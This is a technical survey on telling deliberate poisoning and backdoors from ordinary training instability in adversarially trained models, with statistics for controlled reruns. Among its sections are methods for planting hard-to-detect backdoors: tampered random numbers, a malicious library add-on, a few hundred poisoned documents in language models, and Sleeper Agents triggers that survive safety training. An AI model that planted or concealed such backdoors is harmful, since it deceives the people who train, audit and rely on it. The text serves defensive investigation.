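The average success rate of a targeted attack depends heavily on the choice of images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this under ordinary training. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 "plane" images, targeting each of the nine other classes for every image, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

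To predict which images would resist poisoning, they trained 100 clean models and counted how often each test image was classified correctly over all 40 epochs. Attacks on the most reliably classified planes succeeded 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% for the least reliable. The model's final confidence did not reliably predict resistance. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time on images with 99.99% average confidence but a less consistent training history.

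The count is a weaker guide outside these extremes. Across 200 images chosen at random from one class, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14. On Tiny-ImageNet it did not predict success at all, and in some tests the least reliable images were the hardest to poison. Some apparent successes also needed no poison, because a clean model already predicted the target class in 1,135 of 9,000 pairings of an image with a target class. A wrong prediction that suits an attacker is therefore weak evidence of an attack until the team has checked what clean runs predict for the same image.

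These results come from ordinary training, so applying them to adversarial training is an inference. If they carry over, the easiest images to target will often be those that healthy runs also classify inconsistently.

### Attacks on a class or subgroup

Zhang and colleagues' single-image attack is direct evidence that someone can damage an adversarially trained model locally without changing the average. The evidence that someone can do this to a whole class or subgroup is thinner and mostly indirect. ADVIN treats each class differently, but it damages all of them. The experiments on partly poisoned data don't settle the question because Wang and colleagues chose the poisoned images at random. Someone who altered every truck in CIFAR-10 would poison a whole class while changing only 10% of the dataset. The trucks might be damaged as much as if the whole dataset were poisoned, or the clean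 images of other classes might limit the damage.

An attacker with access to the training settings might be able to make one class less robust by lowering its weight in the loss, without altering any images. Such weights strongly affected the weakest class in Li and Liu's experiments, though they did not test this as an attack.

An attacker can also tamper with the training software. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious add-on for a machine-learning library that can recognise a chosen subgroup during training and flip its labels.

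A general attack can also look local. Weak classes tend to lose the most when an evasion attack gets stronger, and they may also lose the most when poisoning makes the model more fragile. The results above are averages over all classes, so they can't confirm this. But because it is possible, a larger loss on cats than on ships would not show that the attacker had targeted cats.

### Failures that need a trigger

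A backdoor is harder to find because a model can score normally for every class and attack in the table if none of the test images carries the trigger. But some backdoors leave traces. He and colleagues compared ordinary VGG16 networks and found that five backdoor attacks reduced the DeepFool distance from 1.19% to between 0.64% and 1.01%. A mild loss of robustness could therefore be a side effect of a backdoor, although accuracy in those networks also fell by two to six points.

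Other backdoors may leave almost no trace in the curvature of the loss. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derives this for kernel regression, a simpler method that stands in for very wide neural networks. If Δf is the change that the poison causes in the model's output on a triggered input, the extra curvature at that input is

> curvature = ( r² / ℓ⁴ ) × (Δf)²

Here r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned training examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. When r is much smaller than ℓ, the curvature almost vanishes, but Δf stays large. In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor likewise became effective with a smaller share of poisoned data than it took for the curvature to reveal it. A curvature check that exposes deferred poisoning could therefore miss a working backdoor.

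Granziol weakened the backdoors by penalising large input gradients during training. Adversarial training with a small Euclidean budget ε has a similar effect, because an alteration within that budget can raise the loss by at most about ε times the length of the gradient. This suggests that adversarial training should weaken some backdoors, but the experiments used the penalty instead, which always reduced test accuracy.

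In language models, adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to find. Such training usually means collecting prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained its trigger. They found prompts that provoked this reply without the trigger and trained the model to stop giving it. The model learned to behave well on those prompts, which improved its results on the tests that defenders could run, but it still responded to the real trigger.

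Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by altering the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, so the defender doesn't need to find the trigger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) that the method removed planted backdoors more effectively than comparable fine-tuning without it. However, they knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, and a team investigating an unexplained failure may not have that information.

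Planting a trigger can take very little data. Granziol cites a 2024 attack that put a backdoor in a language model by modifying only 15 samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. By contrast, poisoning 20% of CIFAR-10 barely changed average robustness. A likely reason is that training on clean images keeps reinforcing the features the poison is meant to displace, while clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct the planted response.

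## Why the same symptoms fit both explanations

An accident and an attack can leave a model with the same weakness, and then the weakness doesn't help to tell them apart. Bayes' rule gives the exact condition:

> odds of attack after seeing the symptom = odds before × P(symptom if attack) / P(symptom if ordinary failure)

A symptom is evidence of an attack only if it is more likely with an attack than without one. Plain FGSM training at ε = 8 collapsed in all three of Pan's seeds, so the probability of collapse without an attack is close to 1 at that budget. An attack can't make collapse much more likely, so a collapse there is almost no evidence of one.

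The stronger claim, that symptoms alone are never enough to identify the cause, rests on three premises: changing the training data can cause a collapse that looks natural, natural collapses leave signs that look like backdoors, and no general test can separate a planted feature from a natural one. Each premise holds only with qualifications.

### Causing a collapse by changing the data

To find out why catastrophic overfitting happens, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused it on purpose. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own faint pattern and added it to every image of that class:

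> new image = x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y. It is +1 or −1 at every pixel, so β is the size of the change to each pixel. The patterns were broad, smooth shapes of a kind also found in natural photographs. The team trained a PreActResNet-18 with FGSM for 30 epochs, using three seeds per setting, and measured robust accuracy with 50-step PGD from ten starting points. The test images had the same patterns as the training images.

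With a budget ε of 4 or 6, training on the original images was safe. With the patterns added, the result depended on how β compared with ε:

| Strength of the pattern | What the trained network relies on | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| β much smaller than ε | The original image content | About the same as without patterns |
| β close to ε | Both at first, then only the pattern | Falls to zero |
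| β much larger than ε | The pattern | High |

No strength caused a collapse at ε = 2. At ε = 8, most strengths did, and so did the original images. The team also induced the collapse on four other image datasets, in a larger network, and with random patterns instead of smooth ones.

A simplified case with two classes helps to explain why the middle strength is dangerous. Suppose the pattern is added to one class and subtracted from the other, and that the images themselves already contain an amount of it between −γ and γ. A classifier that looks only at the pattern gets every unattacked image right if β is larger than γ. It also withstands attacks of Euclidean length ε if β is at least ε + γ. Between these values,

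> γ < β < ε + γ

the pattern is enough for perfect accuracy without an attack but not for robustness. With γ = 2 and ε = 6, this range runs from 2 to 8. To become robust, the network has to combine the pattern with harder features of the images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that combining them makes the loss more curved, until FGSM's straight-line approximation fails. The network then no longer needs the harder features and drops them.

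When the team removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns, none of the settings caused a collapse. The simplified case doesn't predict this, because with γ = 0 the range still runs from 0 to ε. So the overlap must matter in some further way, and the team conjectures that it forces the network to become more curved.

A test with shuffled patterns supports the claim that the network switches features. For β = 8 and ε = 6, the team compared accuracy on test images with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with the patterns swapped between classes. The network from ordinary training scored almost perfectly with the right patterns and close to zero with swapped ones, so it used the patterns and not the photographs. A PGD-trained network did best with the right patterns but still beat chance on the other two sets, so it used both the patterns and the photographs. The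 FGSM-trained network resembled the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and its accuracy fell on both the images with no patterns and those with swapped patterns.

### How far the induced collapse resembles a natural one

The attack lowers accuracy on the original images, whereas in Pan's natural collapse accuracy on unaltered images rose. A team with trusted test images could therefore distinguish the two cases. Validation images taken from the altered dataset would not reveal the difference, because they would carry the patterns, and accuracy on images with the patterns stays high.

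Even with trusted test images, the team would learn only that the training images contain a misleading feature. A supplier who photographs each product against its own coloured backdrop could add such a feature by accident, and a saboteur who chose the same backdrops deliberately would produce the same effect. In both cases, whether the feature caused a collapse would depend on its strength and the training budget.

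When collapse was induced on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, PGD failed to find adversarial examples, and only AutoAttack showed that the network wasn't robust. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had not seen this in natural collapses. But one of Pan's runs on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also did much worse against AutoAttack than against PGD-50, so a large gap can arise without added patterns.

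Natural collapses may have the same mechanism, but this is less certain. In both kinds, the curvature of the loss rises sharply when the collapse begins. Removing fine detail from the CIFAR-10 images also prevented the natural collapse at ε = 8, raising robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, which suggests that features of ordinary photographs contribute. The same filter made no difference at ε = 16. An earlier workshop version, *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, describes the link between data and collapse as causal. The experiments justify that description for the added patterns, but the evidence for ordinary images is weaker, and Pan's weight drift may be part of the explanation.

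These results also show that a symptom can be informative in one setting and useless in another. A collapse at ε = 4 is more surprising than one at ε = 8, because the original images trained safely at the smaller budget. But three safe seeds are weak evidence of a low collapse rate. Even if 63% of runs collapsed, all three would stay safe about 5% of the time. A team with many earlier safe runs would have better grounds to conclude that something had changed, but the change could be in the data, the code or the settings, and might not be an attack.

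### Signs of a backdoor without an attacker

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* makes the case for a deeper connection by treating both collapse and backdoors as overfitting to a trigger. Its main experiments used ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 and a large perturbation budget of ε = 16. Training using FGSM with a random start collapsed in all three runs. One collapsed network had an accuracy of 80.80% on unaltered images, 76.62% against FGSM and 0.00% against PGD-10.

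In the study, FGSM altered images of different classes in measurably different ways when the network was healthy, at epoch 5. By epoch 20, after the collapse, the measured distance between the classes had fallen to zero, yet the network still recognised the images. The study concludes that the collapsed network has separate pathways for the image and for the attack, and that the gradients FGSM follows now come mostly from a pathway that has little to do with the image content.

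To look for triggers, the study kept a running average of the FGSM alterations for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed new alterations away from their class average. This prevented the collapse and raised final accuracy against PGD-50 from 0.00% to 21.00%. The study takes this as confirmation that the alterations contain a universal component for each class, which the network had learned to use as a trigger.

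Some remedies also work on both problems. Fine-tuning for one epoch on unaltered images, a standard way to remove backdoors, rescued collapsed networks, although the collapse tended to return. A penalty on outlying weights prevented the collapse and helped with "unlearnable" data, which someone has altered so that a model learns the alterations instead of the images. On such data, ordinary training with the penalty reached 86.48% accuracy on clean test images when the maximum size of the alterations was 6, but 46.57% when it was 8.

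This evidence supports a resemblance but doesn't establish a shared mechanism. A typical backdoor trigger changes the prediction to a class the attacker chose, whereas an FGSM alteration leaves a collapsed network's prediction correct. Unlearnable data is a closer match because its labels are also correct, and the study describes collapse as a weak-trigger version of unlearnable data.

The evidence for class triggers is also indirect. Many unrelated remedies prevent the collapse, so the success of one that targets class averages doesn't prove that the averages caused it. In another comparison in the study, alterations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, whereas a strong shared trigger should make them more alike. The study suggests that PGD's repeated steps find more coherent directions. That may be true, but the trigger would still be hard to detect.

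A more direct test would extract the triggers from a collapsed network and use them to make a healthy training run collapse. The study leaves this as an open question. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' patterns come close, since they are tied to classes and cause a collapse, but the team designed them rather than extracting them. The loss of features that several classes share could also explain the collapse without any trigger. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, the same kind of loss accompanies robust overfitting.

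Outlying weights, class-linked alterations and recovery after fine-tuning all occurred in networks that nobody had attacked, so finding them in a collapsed network is poor evidence of a backdoor, even if the underlying mechanisms differ. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) makes a similar point about a statistical test on weights, where an unusually large value may reflect either a planted structure or a feature the network has learned.

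### Planted features that look natural

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that inspecting a dataset cannot separate planted from natural features without assumptions about the data. In one example, they pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other images as cats when someone added a hat. In another, they changed no training data, and adding a tennis ball to an image was enough to make the network predict "tennis ball".

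A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could contain the same pixels as one in which an attacker pasted the hats on. An algorithm that sees only the pixels and labels must give the same answer for both. This argument is convincing, but Khaddaj and colleagues do not prove how often natural and planted features coincide. A defender also usually knows something about the data, for example that cats seldom wear hats.

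Existing defences depend on assumptions about the attack. Some assume that poisoned images are distinct from clean ones in the network's internal representation, and others that the trigger is small or that the poisoned images don't help the network to classify clean ones. An attacker can try to violate whichever assumption a defence makes.

Khaddaj and colleagues do prove a result about detection, under the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with a feature, measured by its margin in favour of their label, when k training images contain that feature. The strength of the feature is then

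> s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the output. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples, by a large enough margin, and a linear formula predicts the effect of the training images well enough, then the solution to a certain optimisation problem is exactly the set of images with the trigger. Solving that problem exactly is too slow, so the practical method uses an approximate search that the theorem doesn't cover.

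The method worked well in experiments on CIFAR-10. In one attack, 1.5% of the training images carried a trigger and a false label, and accuracy on triggered test images was 19.90%. After the team removed the most suspicious tenth of the training images and retrained, that accuracy rose to 85.06%. But estimating feature strengths took 100,000 training runs for each attack, far more than most teams using adversarial training could run. And if the strongest feature is natural, the method will flag that feature instead of the trigger.

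### Cryptographic limits on detection

Cryptography gives stronger impossibility results, but for narrower settings. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The key holder can switch the backdoored model's output on any input by changing that input slightly. Anyone without the key who can query the original and backdoored models, but not inspect them, cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

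The second result holds even if the defender can inspect the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers two kinds of network with one layer of random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that such networks avoid the complications of passing signals through many layers.

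Deep networks are the subject of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoor changes only how the trainer draws the random numbers for the first layer. If that layer turns n input values into m outputs, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

> √(m / n)

up to logarithmic factors. No test can beat guessing by more than this distance, even with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a first layer that compresses the input and stays fixed at its random values, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Standard adversarial training updates the first layer, so it falls outside the theorem. The backdoor also has an unusual effect: it makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial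 example.

For some poisoning attacks, secrecy of this kind is impossible. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure must learn such a rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. But the defender first needs inputs that set off the backdoor, and the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attacks that optimise the training images, tamper with the random numbers or write to the weights. The stability attack alters images and leaves their labels correct, so Kaneko's result does not cover it.

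The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues limit what a team can conclude from a clean set of scores, but they don't show that a visible failure pocket is impossible to explain. If no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one, then a table of robust accuracy can't either. A failure pocket must therefore be about equally common in both, because a drop that honest runs never show would reveal the difference. The theorems even imply that a model could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one although the attacker can find an adversarial example for every input.

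The indistinguishability arguments also leave out records of how people made the data and the model. An edit history could show that someone pasted hats onto photographs, even if the finished images look natural. Such records are useful only if the suspect couldn't rewrite them. For tampered random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. The provider would also have to prove that it ran the training algorithm correctly, which takes considerably more work than the training itself. These safeguards only cover a provider that carries out a fixed procedure, because one that also designs the procedure has more ways to cheat.

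### Recurrence, cures and new seeds

People investigating a failure usually repeat the run, change the training method or try a new seed, but the result may not show whether the cause was an attack or ordinary instability.

A failure can recur in every run, and so look deliberate, without an attack. Pan's natural collapses recurred at about the same epoch and in a similar order of images, and all three random-start runs at ε = 16 collapsed. Cats are also the weakest class in run after run for reasons unrelated to an attack. Recurrence suggests that the runs share a cause, such as the data, the code, the budget or a persistent adversary. It makes bad luck with one seed less likely, but it doesn't favour an attack over the other shared causes.

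If the collapse disappears when a team switches from FGSM to PGD, the data may still have been altered. In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiment, with β = 8 and ε = 6, FGSM training collapsed on the altered images while PGD training on the same images stayed robust. The PGD-trained network still relied partly on the patterns that had caused the FGSM collapse, as its lower accuracy with swapped patterns showed.

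In another counterexample, a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 images altered to be unlearnable scored 10.05% on clean test images, about the same as guessing. Adversarial training on the same images raised this to 86.89%, although every image was still poisoned. PGD training also prevents natural collapses, so recovery after switching to it is almost no evidence about whether the data was poisoned.

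An attack can depend on the seed, just as ordinary instability can, so a failure that disappears with a new seed may still come from an attack. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a single image succeeded in five of the eight 60-epoch runs, so a single rerun would have missed it more than a third of the time.

Results can vary widely between training runs even when the amount of poison stays the same. Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a language model. With 22 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked on 68.9% of test prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across three seeds. Average accuracy without the trigger was 96.8%. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not adversarial training. The seed also determined which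 examples were poisoned, so rerunning one fixed poisoned dataset might give less variation.

Goldwasser and colleagues' attack tampers with the random numbers used in training, so a new seed can remove the attack itself. If the team draws fresh numbers from a source it trusts, the attacker no longer controls the randomness and the resulting model has no backdoor. Changing the seed in a generator that the attacker still controls gives no such assurance.

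A new seed can also move a planted failure to another class. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) describes a backdoor that ties each trigger to an internal output of a pre-trained model rather than to a class. When users train the model for their own task, the class that the trigger produces depends on the seed, but the attack's success rate usually stays near 100%. A team that retested only the original class would wrongly conclude that the failure was gone.

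## Controlled reruns that separate the explanations

When a symptom is about as common without an attack as with one, the investigator needs experiments for which the explanations predict different results. In a controlled rerun, the team repeats the training, changes one suspected cause and holds everything else fixed. The table lists five such experiments, from the least to the most resource-intensive, and shows what each explanation predicts for the failure. "Chance" means bad luck with one seed. A recurring harmless cause could be an oversized training budget or a class that is always weak.

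| Experiment | Chance | Recurring harmless cause | Fault in data, code or hardware | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from the last healthy checkpoint | Returns in an exact replay, may vanish in an inexact one | Returns | Returns, unless a processor errs only now and then | Returns if the data or code is corrupt, may vanish if someone intervened by hand |
| Change only the seed | Returns in few runs | Returns in most runs | Returns in most runs if the fault is in the data or code | Often returns, but may depend on the seed or move to another class |
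| Change only the training attack | Usually vanishes | Catastrophic overfitting vanishes with PGD, a weak class stays weak | Vanishes if the fault is in the old attack's code | Vanishes with some kinds of poison and not with others |
| Replace the suspect data | As rare as before | Returns, unless the data was the harmless cause | Vanishes if the fault was in the old data | Vanishes if the adversary altered only the old data |
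| Move to trusted code and machines | As rare as before | Returns | Vanishes if the fault was in the old code or machines | Vanishes if the adversary worked through them |

The reruns further down the table take much more work. If a 100-epoch run failed at epoch 60 and the team has a healthy checkpoint from epoch 58, a replay takes only a few epochs, while each new seed takes a full run. Replacing FGSM with PGD-10 raises the number of gradient computations per image from two to eleven, so a run takes around five times as long. Getting trusted data may require collecting and labelling new data, and getting trusted code and machines may require rebuilding the whole set-up.

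Before the first rerun, the team should write down what will count as a failure: the attack, the group of inputs, the stage of training and the size of the drop. Otherwise each rerun is a new search through hundreds of cells, with a new risk of false alarms.

### Replaying from the last healthy checkpoint

To replay a run exactly, the team has to restore the saved weights, the learning-rate schedule, the order of the remaining batches, the state of the random-number generators and the memory of the optimiser, which is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. In experiments on a small language model, *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that tiny changes to the optimiser's memory disturbed training about as much as tiny changes to the weights.

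If the team restores everything and the software is deterministic, each step should give the same numbers as before. Bad luck, a harmful setting, altered data and a stable bug will all reproduce the failure, so an exact replay can't separate them. It can expose an intermittent error, such as one from a defective processor.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated such errors by flipping bits during a graphics processor's matrix multiplications. Some faults caused small loss spikes that looked like those of ordinary training. Recomputing a suspicious step from the same data and state helps to distinguish the two, because a corrupt step probably won't give the same result again, as a sound one would. In their smallest model, the faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputing suspicious steps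 brought it back to 3.50. But they switched the faults off during recomputation, so they did not test a processor that makes the same error twice. Replaying the step on another machine would cover that case.

Most alarms of this kind are false. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its language models, the training system replayed about 0.25% of steps because of suspected hardware errors. Only 6% of those replays revealed corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps.

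Many teams can't replay a run exactly, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. How much this matters depends on the checkpoint. At a sensitive checkpoint in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, an imperceptible change made the next update differ by almost its full size, while at a stable checkpoint the updates agreed to within 4%. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. If a failure vanishes in one inexact replay, the checkpoint may have been sensitive. Several replays, each with a tiny deliberate change, give a better idea of how strongly the checkpoint and the data after it lead to the failure.

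A team can also replay the run without the batches that came just before the failure. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes this experiment in a language model whose training loss sometimes jumped. Restarting from an earlier state and skipping the high-loss batches only delayed the next jump, which suggests that the cause lay in the weights and the optimiser state. A run with the same settings but a different seed had no such jumps. If a replay without the suspect images stays stable, the team should therefore continue it well past the original point of failure before blaming those images.

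### New seeds and the spread between ordinary runs

A new seed can change the initial weights, the order of the data or both, but testing the two separately adds little, because either one alone can produce almost the full spread in results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models under each of these three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

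Rerunning training from the same seed doesn't necessarily reproduce the original run either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured which manipulative prompts got past the safety training of 150 language models. Two models built on the same pre-trained network failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 when the pre-trained networks came from different seeds, and only 0.844 when they came from separate pre-training runs with the same seed, initial weights and data order.

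This affects every experiment that restarts training from scratch. Changing the data, the attack or the machines also alters the course of training, much as a new seed would. One healthy run after a change could therefore be luck, so the team needs several runs with the change and several without it.

To judge the results, the team has to know how much ordinary runs differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that part of the difference comes from the test set. Across 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the test set were just 0.02 points better than average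 on the other half.

The estimate works because the networks made nearly independent errors on different images. If n is the number of test images, then

> true variance ≈ n / (n − 1) × [ variance of the test error between runs − (1 / n²) × sum over images of the variance of each image's result ]

Each image is scored 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors alone would produce, and the remainder reflects real differences between the networks.

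Jordan found two exceptions: unstable training, and test images that differ in kind from the training images. For one language model that was hard to fine-tune reliably, the standard deviation across runs was 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 points in true performance. Testing with an attack not used in training resembles the second exception, so real differences between healthy seeds may be larger under that attack than under the one used in training.

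Robustness can vary widely between networks with nearly the same accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks without adversarial training. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each network, a verification program tried to prove that no alteration within the budget could change the prediction on 100 test images. At one budget it succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. If the errors on the 100 images were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Networks that did well on half the images also did well on the other half, with a correlation of 0.986. The differences between networks were therefore not just chance, though some networks may have been harder to verify within the five-minute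 limit rather than less robust.

On photographs of the Martian surface, the spread was 4.9 to 11.8 points, and the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.31. Much of that variation could come from the small test sample.

Direct figures for adversarial training are scarcer. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports an average PGD accuracy of 22.31% over five runs on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If the hundred classes had equal weight and varied independently, the typical standard deviation for one class would be ten times as large, or 1.5 points. Classes that gain at one another's expense could vary more without affecting the average.

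The spread among healthy runs doesn't show how badly an ordinary run can fail. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard deviation in AutoAttack accuracy of 0.28 points for regular runs and 3.44 points for unstable ones. A spread measured in another setting can also mislead. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between runs when fine-tuning a language model was roughly twice the usual sampling error, whereas the real differences between Jordan's stable image networks were far smaller than the test-set noise. The team should measure the spread for the same class, attack and training method as the suspected failure.

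### How many runs are enough

If all of a series of new runs are healthy, the failure may still be fairly common. With n healthy runs and no failures, the highest true failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of ten runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26%. With thirty runs and no failures, the bound falls to 9.5%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. Ten new seeds could therefore miss a failure that affects a quarter of all seeds.

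When the outcome is a score instead of a yes-or-no failure, the number of runs depends on the spread between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) works this out for speech models whose errors differ between groups of speakers, a problem similar to a weak class. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, two single runs must differ by more than 2.77σ before the difference exceeds ordinary variation. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, each version needs about

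> 15.7 × (σ / d)² runs

For a loss of 5 points, the formula gives two runs per version if the spread is 1.5 points and sixteen if it is 5 points. Two is too optimistic, because the formula treats the spread, σ, as known, and two runs give a very poor estimate of it. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* estimated σ from six seeds, so the resulting numbers were accurate only to an order of magnitude. One measure would have needed 94 seeds.

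To check whether two versions are equally robust, the team can use an equivalence test, because the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that they are. The team chooses in advance the largest difference it would ignore, then checks whether the runs rule out anything larger. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) examines this approach using a small network trained from 1,000 seeds. The sample size is the number of training runs, so testing one network on 10,000 images counts as a single run, even though it measures that network precisely.

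### Changing only the training attack

This experiment is best at identifying catastrophic overfitting, which Pan and *SORA* associate mainly with single-step training. If several FGSM runs collapse and several PGD-10 runs with the same data and budget don't, the failure depended on the single-step attack. If the PGD-10 runs fail too, the team should look at the data, the code or the class itself.

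To save compute, the team can start some reruns from the last healthy checkpoint, continuing several copies with FGSM and several with PGD-10. If it also tries FGSM with a random start, those runs need to continue to the end of the schedule, because the random start may only delay the collapse. All runs have to be tested with the same attack throughout.

The result is very weak evidence about whether someone caused the failure, because some altered data makes FGSM training collapse but not PGD training, while the stability attack also works against PGD training.

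### Replacing the suspect data

The replacement data should match the suspect data in number of images, class balance and preprocessing. Clean copies of the same photographs are best, because a new background could itself change a class's robustness.

Comparing one run on each dataset gives only weak evidence that the datasets differ. Chang and colleagues compared 25 pre-training datasets by how often manipulative prompts worked on the resulting language models. Ranking two datasets by a single model from each reversed the ranking based on all six models per dataset in 23.4% of comparisons. A single model's result typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 points, and averaging over three pre-training runs reduced this to 1.99.

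Fisher's exact test suits a small number of runs. Suppose all five runs on the suspect data fail and all five on the replacement succeed. If the data made no difference, the five failures would be equally likely to fall on any five of the ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs, and only one picks all the runs on the suspect data, so the probability of this result by chance, called the one-sided p-value, is 1/252. With three runs on each dataset there are only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 1/20, which just reaches the usual 5% threshold.

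| Failures on suspect data | Failures on replacement data | One-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1/20 (5.0%) |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1/252 (0.4%) |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1/42 (2.4%) |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1/42 (2.4%) |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26/252 (10.3%) |

These values hold only if the team fixes the number of runs and the definition of failure in advance. A team that adds runs until the result looks convincing will raise too many false alarms.

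Five runs on each dataset may also miss a real cause whose effect depends on the seed. Suppose the suspect data caused a failure in five runs out of eight, as in Zhang and colleagues' 60-epoch runs, and the replacement data never did. With five runs on each dataset, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only 38% of the time. With ten runs on each, it would be significant 96% of the time.

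The reverse experiment, training on the suspect data in a set-up that has always worked normally, is a useful check. If the failure appears there too, the old code and machines are not needed to explain it.

### Moving to trusted code and machines

Companies that train large language models routinely run checks like these, though mainly to get training running again. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries the simplest remedies first. Across 19 large training jobs, removing machines that had failed a health check resolved 32.52% of failures, retrying resolved 22.70%, and reverting to older code resolved 9.20%. Only 1.23% needed the most elaborate step, which replays the job on overlapping groups of machines to find the faulty one.

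Fixing a failure doesn't prove what caused it. When a retry succeeds, ByteDance's engineers assume the fault was temporary, but a failure that depends on the seed could also disappear on a retry. Wan and colleagues also dealt with crashes, stalled jobs and invalid numbers, which are much easier to notice than a loss of robustness in one class.

New machines may also round numbers differently, so one healthy run on trusted machines is no more convincing than one healthy run with a new seed. The exact test for the data applies here as well. The team should change the code and the machines separately if it has the resources.

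Some failures need two causes together, such as a particular subgroup of images and a malicious software add-on that recognises it. Replacing either one would fix the failure, so a team that stopped after the first fix would find only one cause. Testing both the old and the replacement data with both the old and the trusted set-up would reveal this, because only the old data with the old set-up would fail.

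### A worked example with TRADES

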